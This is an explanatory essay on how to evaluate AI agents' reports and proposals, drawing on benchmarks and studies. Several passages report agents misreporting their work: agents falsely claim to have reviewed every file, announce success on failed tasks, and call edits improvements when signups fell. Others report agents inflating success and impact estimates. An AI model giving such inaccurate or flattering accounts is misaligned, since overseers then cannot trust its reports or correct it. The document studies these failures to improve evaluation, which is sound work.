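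An agent can rely on evidence without weighing it. Under part of Ma and colleagues' reward, when the agent calls its results useless, the trainer inserts a relevant passage written by a language model, which may be false, and rewards the agent for becoming more interested. This teaches the agent to respond to what it reads, but not to question whether it is true. In *DRNOISE* (2026), research agents often adopted a false conclusion from one plausible document on tasks they had solved correctly without it, sometimes when they had already retrieved records that contradicted it. Stronger verification recovered much, but not all, of the lost performance.

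### An agent's report of its own work

Once the agent has acted, the evaluator needs to know what happened, and the agent's final message is a poor guide even to what it did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review sets of files and report how they had done it. Every set was small enough for the models to read in full. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though the researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen a single line unique to it.

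An incomplete review can be reasonable if the agent admits to it. The report was misleading in 80.4% of the incomplete runs, falsely claiming a complete review in 52.8% and not mentioning the gap in 27.5%. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects planted in the files about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read something from every file. An LLM judge sorted the reports into these categories, so some labels may be wrong, but a program determined which files each agent had read.

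The log of the agent's actions was enough to expose these claims, but it is less useful for checking whether an action had its intended effect. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 recorded conversations between AI customer-service agents and simulated customers, in which the agents had to make changes such as rebooking flights or issuing refunds. The benchmark checks the database afterwards. In 36% of the 1,730 runs that failed, the agent ended by announcing success.

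Advani then asked five LLM judges to find the false announcements. He varied their instructions and, in one condition, gave them the full task specification. He scored them by how often they rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. No judge scored above 0.65, and they tended to accept confident closing messages. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that some tasks in an earlier version of the same benchmark require no change to the database, so a successful conversation can end just like a failed one.

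But the records did contain useful information, since a simple classifier using only word patterns scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. The judges were also older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they may have been part of the problem.

False announcements made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could verify the result independently. The telecom tasks differed in other ways too, and Advani cautions that establishing the cause would take more settings of this kind.

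### Three evaluators and one agent

Hyundoo Park and Byungho Choi tested more directly whether a better judge can make up for missing evidence. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, a preliminary draft from July 2026, they had an agent edit a small web app to increase signups. The agent could change the landing page, the signup steps and the marketing text. They kept the model, its tools and the task the same, and changed only the evaluator, which accepted or rejected each edit and gave the agent feedback. If the evaluator rejected an edit, the app returned to its last accepted version.

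Under self-evaluation, the app kept any edit for which the agent changed a file and gave a reason. The second evaluator, a stronger model acting as a judge, read the agent's summary, the complete files, the exact changes and its own past verdicts. It was told to demand evidence, to reject by default, and that decorative additions could bloat the page and hurt signups. The third evaluator ignored what the agent had written and kept an edit only if the number of signups rose.

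The signups came from simulated visitors. A program calculated their probability of signing up from four features of the app: whether the page had a clear prompt to sign up, the size of the page, the number of steps and the length of the text. It used the same visitors before and after each edit, so chance could not make a worse page look better. The program ran on a network that the agent could not reach. To test this, Park and Choi put a secret string on that network and searched the agent's output for it in every cycle, but it never appeared.

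Each evaluator governed three runs of six cycles, which makes 54 cycles in all. The agent claimed that its edit was an improvement every time. In 56% of the cycles, signups stayed the same or fell. The percentages in the draft imply these counts, and the signup figures are averages over three runs that started at about 33:

| | Agent itself | Strong judge | Signup check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits kept that did not help | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
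| Edits kept that helped | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Highest signups reached | 95 | 100 | 113 |
| Signups at the end | 77 | 87 | 113 |

The strong judge was better than the agent at rejecting bad edits, but 44% of the edits it kept reduced signups. It approved a restyled top section with a list of benefits as a clean change, and signups fell by 23. It also rejected three of the eight edits that increased signups. Two of these were rewrites that it judged to have broken some links, and they would have added 15 and 16 signups. A stricter judge would have kept fewer bad edits but probably rejected more good ones.

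In one of the self-evaluated runs, the agent removed two unnecessary steps, rewrote the landing page and removed a verification step, and signups rose from 33 to 104. It then added praise from customers, an email box and a testimonial, and signups fell to 91. The agent described all six edits as improvements. Its early guesses were good because the page had obvious faults, and all three evaluators saw an improvement in the first cycle. Once those faults were gone, ideas that sounded good no longer reliably increased signups.

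Park and Choi also ran a control task in which anyone could see success in the files. The app needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. The same strong judge accepted every edit that met more of the requirements and rejected every edit that did not, so the gap between the judge and the outside check disappeared. Self-evaluation still failed, and half of the edits it kept achieved nothing. The judge could therefore assess the agent's work well when the files showed whether an edit had succeeded.

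The signup check had also given the agent the number of signups each edit gained or lost, which might have helped it come up with better ideas. When Park and Choi told it only whether the app had kept each edit, the final average was 110 signups instead of 113, so most of the benefit seems to have come from rejecting bad edits.

Park and Choi started from a real web service that an autonomous agent had run for six weeks. The agent judged its own cycles by whether they produced a new analytical idea. It accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, signups and payments stayed at zero or flat. After the operators switched to an outside check of real results, the agent moved from analysis to releasing changes. Park and Choi present this single case only as motivation.

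### How far to trust the experiment

The draft comes from two independent researchers, who describe it as a pilot and plan a larger study. It covers one agent model, one open-ended task and three runs for each evaluator. The judge kept 4 of 10 bad edits, and even if those edits were independent, its true error rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The draft's discussion describes the judge as barely better than self-evaluation, a stronger claim than these numbers or its own results section support.

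The signup check's perfect record was also inevitable, because it kept an edit only when signups rose, and the experiment defined a good edit as one that raised signups. The informative results are how often the other evaluators' verdicts differed from the signup results, and that the judge's verdicts always matched them in the control task.

Park and Choi also changed their main measure. Their plan counted a mistake only when an evaluator kept an edit with exactly zero effect. By that definition, no evaluator made any mistakes on the main task, because all the bad edits they kept reduced signups. Counting losses is clearly more sensible, and Park and Choi disclose the change in the draft, but they had not completed the procedure for committing to their plan before they took the measurements.

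The simulated visitors are a more serious weakness. They responded to only four features, and the company's apparent trustworthiness was not one of them, so adding a testimonial could only make the page larger and the text longer. The judge could not learn this, because it saw its own past verdicts but not their effects on signups. With different visitors, some of its mistakes would have been correct decisions. Park and Choi accept that the size of the gap depends on how they built the simulation, but reply that many plausible ideas also fail in real website experiments, about two-thirds by some reports.

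The experiment is therefore good evidence that a capable judge can fail when the files do not contain the answer, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens on real websites. It also did not test a judge that reads both the edits and the signup figures, which is the setup a company would be most likely to use.

### When the metric from the world is a proxy

One of the three rejections counted as the judge's mistakes may have been correct. The agent had removed the email confirmation step, and signups rose by 7. The judge rejected the edit because it would inflate the number of unverified signups. If the company wants customers, the judge was probably right, and the outside check would have kept a harmful edit. In the run that reached 104 signups, 9 came from removing a verification step.

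Visits, signups and revenue are therefore proxies too. A misleading headline brings in visitors, and making a subscription hard to cancel can raise revenue for a while. These metrics are still better than the agent's report because the agent can't increase them just by describing its work well. Park and Choi suggest using several signals and adjusting them for quality. For example, a company could count only people who confirm their address and still use the service a month later. This count is closer to what the company wants but takes a month longer to measure.

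Real metrics also change for reasons unrelated to the agent. A simulation can send the same visitors through both versions of a page, but a company has to show each version to a different random group and allow for chance differences between the groups. Suppose 3% of visitors normally sign up. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 4%, by the usual statistical standard, a company needs about 5,300 visitors for each version, which would take 11 weeks on a site with 1,000 visitors a week. Detecting a rise to 3.15% would take about 210,000 visitors for each version, or roughly eight years on the same site.

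A rule that keeps only measurable gains would reject many small improvements, most maintenance (which prevents losses rather than producing gains), and the first half of any change that helps only once the second half is finished. Park and Choi acknowledge this and suggest applying the strict rule only when the metric has been flat for some time. For other work, an evaluator can look for more direct evidence of a change's effect. After a dependency update, for example, the evaluator can check that the known vulnerability is gone without waiting for revenue to change.

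### Asking for evidence in proportion to the stakes

Demanding strong evidence for every proposal adds to the advantage that easily proved work already has. Anyone can confirm a broken link by clicking on it, but signs that customers are losing trust in a company may be scattered across support messages, cancellations and unrecorded conversations. If every proposal needs the same standard of proof, an agent will do best by reporting problems like broken links.

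The Context Grounding Score could have this effect, since one unsupported claim reduces a message's score to zero and large problems usually take more claims to explain. If each claim has a 98% chance of being correct, a message with twenty claims passes only 67% of the time.

The simplest way to judge how much evidence to ask for is to consider what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the chance that the problem is real, *B* the benefit of acting if it is, and *L* the loss from acting if it isn't. Without more evidence, acting makes sense when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. A check that settled the question for certain would be worth at most the smaller of those two amounts. Three invented proposals show how much this varies:

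| Proposal | *p* | *B* | *L* | Decision without a check | Most a check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a link that seems broken | 95% | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | Act | 15 seconds |
| Replace payment code that seems faulty | 90% | 40 hours | 40 hours | Act | 4 hours |
| Redesign signup because customers seem to distrust it | 30% | 40 hours | 40 hours | Don't act | 12 hours |

The agent should just repair the link. It should examine the payment code carefully before replacing it, even though it is already fairly sure. The redesign has the weakest evidence, so the agent could not raise it if every proposal had to meet the same standard of proof, yet more information is worth the most here. The agent should therefore propose a few hours of investigation instead of a redesign. A real check is less certain than the one in the table and so worth less, but the three cases would usually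 stay in the same order.

An agent can also match the strength of its action to the strength of its evidence. In Bui and Evangelopoulos' payment example, the agent stays silent at first, notifies the developer as the evidence builds up, and can then draft the migration if the developer asks for help. An agent that suspects a large problem early can write "two customers have complained about this, and nobody measures it", which doesn't overstate its thin evidence. An evaluator should give that message more credit than a confident one based on the same two complaints.

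In *Insights Generator* (2026), experts reviewed suggestions drawn from the logs of AI agents and gave each one four separate scores from 1 to 5: whether its claim was true, whether it explained the cause, how well specific records supported it, and whether the suggested improvement was concrete and "proportionate to the evidence". Because the scores are separate, a modest suggestion based on limited evidence can do well on the last one. The target was 5 to 10 minutes per suggestion, even with a coding assistant to help the experts search the logs. At that rate, reviewing twenty proposals a day would take a team 100 to 200 minutes, so it makes sense to reserve such reviews for proposals where a mistake would have serious consequences.

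Some proposals may need a particular piece of evidence, such as a link to the failing test, before anyone considers them. For the rest, people should decide in advance how serious each kind of action is. If the agent estimates the stakes itself, it can lower the standard of evidence it has to meet by describing a risky change as minor.

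## Measuring whether a proposal tackles what matters most

A proposal can rest on good evidence and still be a poor use of time. An agent may correctly identify and repair a broken link while a fault that delays every release remains unfixed. To notice this, an evaluator has to compare the value of different proposals, which means estimating their benefits before anyone can observe them.

### The leverage calculation

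The net value of a proposal is roughly

*V* = *pB* − *E* − *R* − (1 − *p*)*D*

where *p* is the chance that it succeeds, *B* is the benefit if it does, *E* is the cost of carrying it out, *R* is the cost of reviewing it, and *D* is the damage if it fails. Its *leverage* is *V* minus the net value of the best other use of the same time. Every term has to be in the same unit, such as hours of the team's time, so the evaluator converts the agent's running costs into hours too.

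Suppose an agent has time for only one of three jobs before the next release. It can fix an unreliable test that sometimes fails for no reason, fix the fault that makes releases fail, or rewrite the whole release system. With invented numbers, in hours:

| Proposal | *p* | *B* | *E* + *R* | *D* | *V* | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test fix | 95% | 8 | 1 | 2 | 6.5 | −11.5 |
| Release fix | 60% | 40 | 4 | 5 | 18 | 11.5 |
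| Rewrite | 20% | 150 | 10 | 20 | 4 | −14 |
| Nothing | – | – | – | – | 0 | −18 |

Each of the three jobs should save the team more time than it takes, so an evaluator who scored each one alone would approve them all, and might prefer the test fix because it nearly always succeeds. But an agent that does the test fix gives up the release fix, which leaves the team 11.5 hours worse off than if it had done the release fix. Economists call the value of the best alternative given up the *opportunity cost*. It depends entirely on the other jobs, so an evaluator can't find it by examining the test fix alone.

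Ranking all the candidates on one list makes the loss visible. An evaluator can also measure *regret*, the net value of the best candidate minus that of the one the agent chose. The regret is zero for the release fix, 11.5 hours for the test fix and 14 hours for the rewrite. Doing nothing has a regret of 18 hours, which a score covering only the proposals an agent shows would miss.

Dividing the hours each proposal saves by the hours it is expected to take would give a different ranking. The test fix saves 6.9 hours for each expected hour of work, and the release fix only 4. This ratio is a good guide if the team has plenty of similar tests to fix, since four such fixes would be worth 26 hours and take less time than one release fix. If there is only one unreliable test, choosing by the ratio would leave most of the available time unused.

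Regret also depends on who writes the list. If an agent lists only unreliable tests, its regret will be zero when it fixes the worst of them. An agent could also make its favourite proposal look better by listing it with weak ones. The list should therefore include candidates from the team's backlog, from users and preferably from other agents.

### Inferring a team's goals from its bug fixes

An evaluator who wants to measure regret needs some record of what was worth doing. Google Labs, the group behind Jules, has tried to recover one from a team's history. It took 705 bugs and 1,178 code changes from Google's internal projects and grouped the bugs by when engineers dealt with them and how similar they were in meaning. The group hypothesizes that when engineers report and fix several related bugs within a short time, the bugs often belong to one larger effort. For example, timeouts in a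 sandbox (an isolated place to run code), faulty configuration of a related service and unreliable network tests might all be part of an effort to make the sandbox more reliable.

The researchers then had an agent explore the code and suggest what needed attention. After one round of exploration, its suggestions averaged 4.5 out of 5 for relevance. Complex problems were harder, with a Hit@5 of 33% after two rounds and 57% after three.

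*Hit@5* is the share of cases in which a correct answer appears among the agent's top five suggestions. If an agent investigates ten problems and includes a correct diagnosis in its top five for four of them, its Hit@5 is 40%. A correct diagnosis counts as much in fifth place as in first, even if the other four suggestions are worthless. That is reasonable for a tool that gives a developer a short list to read. Hit@5 is much less informative for an agent that acts on its first suggestion. The relevant measure for that agent is Hit@1, which can be far lower.

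Google calls these results preliminary but also says the improvement proves the value of extra exploration. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of problems. With 30 problems, hits would have risen from 10 to 17, and some of that gain could be luck if the agent's answers vary between runs.

A more basic weakness of the labels is that past fixes record what a team chose to fix. Engineers may have chosen those bugs because they were easy or because a manager complained. A serious problem that nobody noticed leaves no cluster of fixes, and neither does a single rare fault that could destroy a customer's data. If the agent proposes working on something more important than what the team did, its proposal counts as a miss. An agent could score perfectly by reproducing the team's priorities, even where those priorities were wrong.

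Relevance also differs from benefit. All three jobs in the release example are highly relevant to a team struggling with releases, so scoring each one 5 for relevance would not help anyone choose among them.

Bui and Evangelopoulos, whose paper Google's post accompanies, prefer another way to collect data. They warn against treating every task a team completed as an opportunity the agent missed, and recommend recording events as they happen. The agent would run in *shadow mode*, deciding what it would propose without showing anything, and the evaluator would keep every candidate. This would produce the common list of candidates that a regret calculation needs, although annotators would still have to judge how much each candidate was worth.

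### PROBE and the one planted problem

A benchmark designer can avoid guessing at a team's priorities by inventing the workplace. Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues (2026) did this in their PROBE benchmark, described in *Beyond Reactivity*. They had GPT-4.1 generate 1,000 cases from real LinkedIn profiles, each with a fictional employee, about 80 emails, calendar entries and documents, and around 25 possible actions. The documents contain evidence of one critical problem, called a bottleneck, such as missing paperwork that is holding up a client. Exactly one of the actions resolves it.

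The agent has to find the documents that reveal the problem, say what the problem is, and choose the right action with the right details, such as whom to email and about which file. Pasternak and colleagues score the search by F₁, the same measure of overlap that appears in the Context Grounding Score. An LLM judge gives 1, 0.5 or 0 for the diagnosis, and also for the details of the action if the agent has chosen the correct one. Some of the results were:

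| Model | Finding the documents | Diagnosing the problem | Resolving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.20 |

The best score for resolving the problem was 0.40, but this may include many half marks, so the models may have fully solved fewer than 40% of the cases. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were both released in August 2025.

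The models failed mostly at diagnosis. Across the five models whose errors the researchers analysed, 74% of failed diagnoses had the wrong root cause, and many blamed the wrong person. Models that diagnosed the problem correctly seldom chose the wrong action, but they often left out a critical detail. GPT-4.1-mini matched GPT-5 on diagnosis despite finding few of the right documents. It may have guessed some problems from the description of the employee's job, which PROBE also supplies.

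Three people with degrees in mathematics or computer science tried cases shortened from about 108,000 tokens to about 1,000. They averaged 0.71 for diagnosis and 0.67 for resolution, although one scored only 0.46 for diagnosis. The problems are therefore mostly solvable once the irrelevant documents are removed, but these scores cannot be fairly compared with those of models.

PROBE rewards an agent for noticing something important that nobody mentioned, which is closer to measuring leverage than checking whether the agent passes a test. But each case contains only one planted problem among irrelevant documents, so the agent never has to choose between a serious problem and smaller ones that are easier to fix. A designer could add this choice by planting several problems with known values and measuring regret, the difference between the value of the best choice and the value of the agent's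 choice. An agent that fixed a harmless problem perfectly would then lose most of its score.

### Hidden intentions and work already owed

An agent can also miss what matters within an assigned task. *π-BENCH* (2026) tests this with five simulated users, including a pharmacist and a trainee lawyer, who each give the agent 20 tasks over a series of sessions. Every task begins with a short request that leaves out some of what the user wants. The benchmark contains 524 of these *hidden intentions*, such as a file name format the user chose weeks earlier.

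The agent can satisfy a hidden intention without being told about it, or it can ask a question that brings it out. If it does neither, the simulated user eventually supplies the information. The proactivity score is

(intentions satisfied unprompted + intentions drawn out by a question) / all hidden intentions

A separate completeness score measures how many of the task's requirements the agent met by the end. GPT-5.4 had the highest proactivity score (67.0%), and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest completeness score (67.6%).

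Completeness and proactivity scores can differ widely. Kimi K2.5 scored 61.6% for completeness but only 43.1% for proactivity, so it could often do the work once the user had spelled it out. The gap was widest when agents prepared legal matters to hand over to somebody else. They averaged 84.1% for completeness and 38.1% for proactivity because they drafted the requested document but left the user to point out missing materials and follow-up work, a failure that a score based only on the finished document would have missed.

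Remembering earlier sessions with the user helped proactivity more than completeness. When the researchers removed the sessions that a task depended on, proactivity fell by 9.5 points on average and completeness by 2.5.

*π-BENCH* gives every hidden intention the same weight, so a file name counts as much as a missing legal document. It also gives a question as much credit as a correct guess, which could reward an agent for asking about everything. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) addresses the second weakness by comparing agents after the same number of questions. Another concern is that GPT-5.4 played the users and graded open-ended work while also being one of the models under test. Experts who checked the judgements disagreed with fewer than 4% of them, but their checks do not show whether real users would behave like the simulated ones.

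Newer models do much better at finding work that somebody has already requested. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a simulated company where 120 tasks are scattered through employees' messages, meetings and files. The agent must find each task and carry it out, and a program checks what changed in the company's systems. Of 17 models, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest overall score, 0.698, and found 95% of the tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol found 99% but scored only 0.541 overall, because it often stopped to ask a question when it could have finished the work.

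This test differs from PROBE, so the rise from 0.40 to 0.698 does not measure progress. The tasks are also obligations, and the agent is supposed to do all of them. AutoBuddy, the agent that Chen and colleagues ran with each model, ranks its tasks by urgency, impact and effort, but the ranking does not affect the score. Unneeded work does not affect the overall score either. Grok 4.7 came fourth even though it treated about 68 finished items per run as still open. The researchers report such mistakes in a separate precision score, but an evaluator who looked only at the overall ranking of models would miss them.

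*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing work that an agent chooses, because it includes opportunities, defined as optional benefits whose omission causes no loss. Twenty human annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models across everyday situations. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave an acceptable response 72.9% of the time. Overall, the models did about as well on opportunities (55.9%) as on risks (56.0%). But the annotators judged each response by itself, so an acceptable reminder about a small discount would count as much as one that saved somebody from missing a flight.

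All these benchmarks test whether an agent can find a need, and some test whether it can meet that need. None requires the agent to give up a worthwhile job for a better one, so a high score is weak evidence of leverage.

### Inflated claims of impact

A serious objection to scoring leverage directly is that it replaces something checkable with speculation. Nobody knows in advance that the release fix has a 60% chance of success or would save 40 hours. If the agent supplies these numbers, it can win by making large claims. Without any change to the code, doubling the claimed benefit of the rewrite from 150 hours to 300 raises its net value from 4 hours to 34 and moves it from the worst of the three jobs to the best.

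Agents overestimate their chances of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate the probability that they would succeed at a task before, during and after it. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. In the release example, the release fix is worth 25.7 hours with a 77% chance of success, but only 0.9 hours with a 22% chance, which is less than the test fix is worth.

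*ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, describes an agent that was trying to improve how a learning system reuses past experience. The agent predicted that results would "improve substantially", but they stayed near zero. Later it described its work as being in a strong state when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the existing method it was meant to beat. It made these claims after changing code or starting a job, before testing anything.

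These look like ordinary mistakes, but if estimates of impact decided which proposals won, training would reinforce the mistakes that most exaggerated a proposal's impact. Benefit is easier to exaggerate than probability, because a probability cannot exceed 100% and a task usually succeeds or fails within days. A claimed benefit, such as a new design saving a company thousands of hours, has no upper limit, and it may be years before anyone can refute it.

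But leaving benefit out of the score doesn't avoid the problem. The score that favoured 32 chores over one large repair still relied on an estimate of benefit, because it counted every confirmed result as worth the same. A rough estimate can be much better than that. In the release example, the release fix stays ahead of the test fix unless its chance of success falls below about 34%, so the evaluator doesn't need to know whether that chance is 50% or 70%.

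### Making estimates harder to inflate

An evaluator can ask for ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose the release fix has a 30% to 80% chance of success and would save 20 to 60 hours. Its net value could then be from −1.5 to 43 hours. If the test fix has a 90% to 98% chance and would save 5 to 10 hours, its net value is between 3.3 and 8.8 hours. The ranges show that the release fix is probably better but could be a waste of time, so more information about it would be useful.

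However, a range does not determine which job to choose. Ranking by the lowest value selects the test fix and brings back the bias towards small, safe work, while ranking by the highest value rewards grand claims. An agent can also give a range so wide that it is unlikely to be wrong.

Scoring forecasts afterwards discourages both exaggeration and vagueness. A common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1, failure counts as 0, and lower scores are better. An agent that succeeds 22% of the time but always predicts 77% averages 0.47. It would average 0.17 if it always predicted 22%, and even 50% every time would average 0.25.

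The Brier score would make a poor reward for choosing work, though. An agent that does chores with a 98% success rate and forecasts that rate correctly averages 0.02, while an equally well-calibrated agent attempting the release fix averages a worse 0.24. Rewarding good forecasts would push an agent towards predictable jobs. Using past forecasts to correct new ones is safer. If an agent's predictions of 77% for large repairs have come true 22% of the time, the evaluator can read the next one as 22%. This requires a track record for each kind of work, which is hard to build for large repairs because they are rare.

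Forecasts of benefit are harder to score, because the evaluator has to know what would have happened without the work. Outcomes are also known only for proposals that somebody carried out. A team that always rejects rewrites will never find out whether it was right to. It could occasionally try a promising proposal that narrowly lost, which takes resources but produces evidence the team would never get by always following its usual ranking.

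Another remedy is to give credit for a short first step that could settle the question. Suppose a two-hour experiment would show conclusively whether the rewrite can work, and would leave time for either large job. One time in five the answer would be yes, and the rewrite would gain the team a net 140 hours. Otherwise the agent would do the release fix, worth 18. After subtracting the two hours for the experiment, the average gain is 40.4 hours, compared with 18 for starting on the release fix immediately. A less reliable experiment, which approved 90% of workable rewrites and 30% of unworkable ones, would still gain an average of 26.4 hours. The experiment is therefore the best next step, even though the rewrite is the worst of the three jobs to start today.

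*Second-Order Problem Solving for Recursive Self-Improvement in Formal Verification* (2026) uses a rule of this kind in a system that investigates problems in its own workflow. The workflow is for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software is correct. Before each check, a language model records its hypothesis, the result that would distinguish it from other explanations, and a spending limit. Among the checks it can afford, it looks for one whose result would change the planned fix or rule out an explanation. A model later compares the result with the recorded prediction. If a script crashes, the system records a failed check, not evidence against the hypothesis. The rule relies on the model's judgement and does not calculate the value of the information.

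An agent can still persuade a team to run an experiment by inflating its claims, but the team then loses two hours instead of the time a failed rewrite would take. A greater danger is that an agent collects credit for one investigation after another, so an evaluator should give credit only if the agent stated beforehand which decision the result could change. A first step can also be too small to test an idea well. The research agent that Kirgis and colleagues studied had good early ideas but dropped them after weak tests, so a small experiment can lead a team to abandon a large project that deserved a better test.

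Finally, someone other than the proposing agent can make the estimate. Kaddour and colleagues found that a model's predicted success rates most closely matched the actual rates when they told it to look for bugs. They also found that estimates made before the work tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards with more information, though the difference was not always statistically significant. An evaluator could therefore have a separate model look for reasons a proposal will fail before any work begins.

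That model may share the proposer's blind spots, especially if it is a copy, and all the estimates in the study were still overconfident. If developers train the proposing agent against that model, the agent can learn which arguments raise the model's estimates. A better estimate of the chance of success also doesn't show how much success would be worth, which the team usually knows better than any model. The team could write down in advance what solving each of its known problems would be worth and have the models estimate only the chance of success. This prevents the agent from inventing large benefits, but it assigns no value to problems the team has not noticed, where an unprompted proposal could help most.

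## Conditions a proposal must meet before it is scored

An evaluator who has estimated a proposal's leverage still has to combine that estimate with the proposal's other qualities, such as its evidence and tests. The usual method is a *weighted sum*, in which the evaluator scores each quality, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds the results, so strength in one quality makes up for weakness in another. Strength elsewhere cannot make up for failing a *gate*, which is a condition the proposal must meet before it is scored.

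Suppose a team scores proposals from 0 to 5 on four qualities:

| | Evidence (30%) | Test plan (30%) | Clarity (20%) | Leverage (20%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chore | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Important repair | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3.3 |

The chore wins despite having no leverage, because 80% of the weight goes to qualities that small jobs easily have. If the team requires a leverage score of at least 3, the chore drops out and the repair wins. If it instead requires a test-plan score of at least 3, the repair drops out and the chore wins. The choice of gate therefore determines whether the team risks letting through important work that nobody knows how to test, or risks blocking it.

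The team could change the weights instead. The repair scores higher than the chore once leverage has about 30% of the weight and the other three weights shrink in proportion. But a perfectly documented proposal with no leverage would still score 3.5 and beat one that scored 3 on everything. Bad weights can do much more damage than this. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) gives a faulty rubric for a memo on whether to freeze a project for external review. It awards 5 points each for the correct filename, an error figure and clear headings, but only 1 for recommending the freeze, so a memo without the recommendation could score 15 out of 16.

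A weighted sum works well when strength in one quality can offset weakness in another. It also keeps information that a gate discards, since a gate at 3 treats a 2.9 like a 0. To choose between them, the team can ask whether anything else could make up for the weakness. Leverage is a good candidate for a gate, because clarity can't make a worthless job worth doing. A weak test plan may take only an hour to fix, so it is often better to send the proposal back for improvement than to reject it.

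A large penalty is a compromise between the two. *Eat Your Precision* (2026), which is about grading answers, instructs a judge to make a violation lower the score by at least as much as meeting more of the other criteria could raise it. In the team's rubric, deducting more than 0.7 points for zero leverage would put the repair ahead, but a chore with a larger lead would need a larger deduction.

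### The Thoughtbox rubric

Thoughtbox is a software project with a daily automated job that collects recent code changes, papers and blog posts and asks a language model for two or three proposed improvements. Thoughtbox's *Phase 1 Proposal Eval Rubric (Anti-Slop Filter)* has five gates:

| Gate | What the proposal must include | What passing does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence links | At least one link from that day's collected sources | That the source shows a need for the change |
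| Touch points | At least two plausible files or folders to change | That changing them is worthwhile |
| Test plan | A unit test and an integration test related to the change | That the tested behaviour matters to anyone |
| Rollout and rollback | A way to release the change safely and undo it | That undoing it would work |
| Acceptance criteria | At least two objective conditions that someone can check | That meeting them helps a user |

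All five gates check how a proposal is documented, not whether it is useful. The rollout gate also requires risky changes to start switched off, but that limits harm rather than showing a benefit. The gates are still useful because they would stop a proposal that gives a maintainer nothing to assess, such as one to "modernize" something without naming any files or tests, before it took up anyone's time.

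Proposals that pass receive scores from 0 to 5 for specificity (25% of the total), testability (20%), impact (20%), evidence (15%), scope control (10%) and feasibility (10%). They need 80 points out of 100 to be eligible. A proposal with 0 for impact, which the rubric calls "cosmetic", and 5 for everything else gets 80 and is eligible, while one with 5 for impact and 3 for everything else gets only 68. If fewer than two proposals qualify, the threshold drops to 70, but only for low-risk work that is "heavily testable". The lower threshold helps proposals that are easy to prove, and the one with 68 points would still fail.

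The rubric warns against always choosing documentation-only proposals. Its tie-breakers favor work that reduces debugging time or improves compatibility with other software, but they affect only proposals that already qualify. A minimum impact score of 3, which the rubric describes as "useful but narrow", would prevent the cosmetic proposal from qualifying.

Thoughtbox's *AgentOps* instructs the judging model to apply the gates first and then score each candidate. The model is told to be conservative and pass only what is "clearly actionable and evidence-linked", which makes it strict about vagueness but not about value. The sample output, though only an illustration, gives a total of 86 for scores that come to 84 under the rubric's weights. A program should do the arithmetic when two points could decide whether a proposal qualifies.

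The proposing model's instructions list nearly all the same required fields, so a proposal can pass largely by following the template. According to the same instructions, the model ["should almost always be able to produce 2–3 proposals"](Thoughtbox), which encourages it to fill in the template even on days when nothing needs doing.

*MetaRubric* (2026) describes a related weakness of LLM judges, called vacuous credit, in which they give a generic statement as much credit as the specific content a criterion requires. For example, "Revert the change if problems appear" could fill the rollback field of almost any proposal.

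Thoughtbox also bans impact figures that the supplied data don't support, and it uses a filter to catch them. According to Thoughtbox's *AgentOps Phase 1.2* (2026), the first filter wrongly flagged version numbers such as "MCP v2" and missed "2x" at the end of a line. The developers fixed both faults but acknowledge that such a filter will always miss numbers written as words, such as "forty percent". The ban makes it harder for a proposal to win with inflated numbers, but it also excludes honest rough estimates. The judge then has to score impact from words such as "significantly".

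Thoughtbox's *AgentOps* (2026) reports that its software tests passed and that spot checks of a real run found genuine sources. These results show that the filters work on the tested cases, but not whether the gates improved the proposals or whether the proposals helped anyone.

### Experiments with gated rewards

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of gates and weighted sums for choosing agents' proposals. The closest experiments use rubrics as rewards to train models on assigned questions. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two ways to compute the reward. A judge can mark each criterion separately, with a program adding up the weighted results, or the judge can read the whole rubric and give one overall score.

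*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests whether adding up criteria causes harm. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to answer medical questions. One version of the reward added up the credit for each criterion. Another kept the criteria's wording but sorted them into groups, and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. The researchers' own method, ProRubric, rewrites each group as a single description and adds a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit.

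They measured *coverage*, the score on detailed criteria for each question, and *appropriateness*, the score on criteria that doctors had written and that the researchers kept out of training. The results for the trained models are averages over three runs:

| | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
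| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 35.1 | 36.3 |

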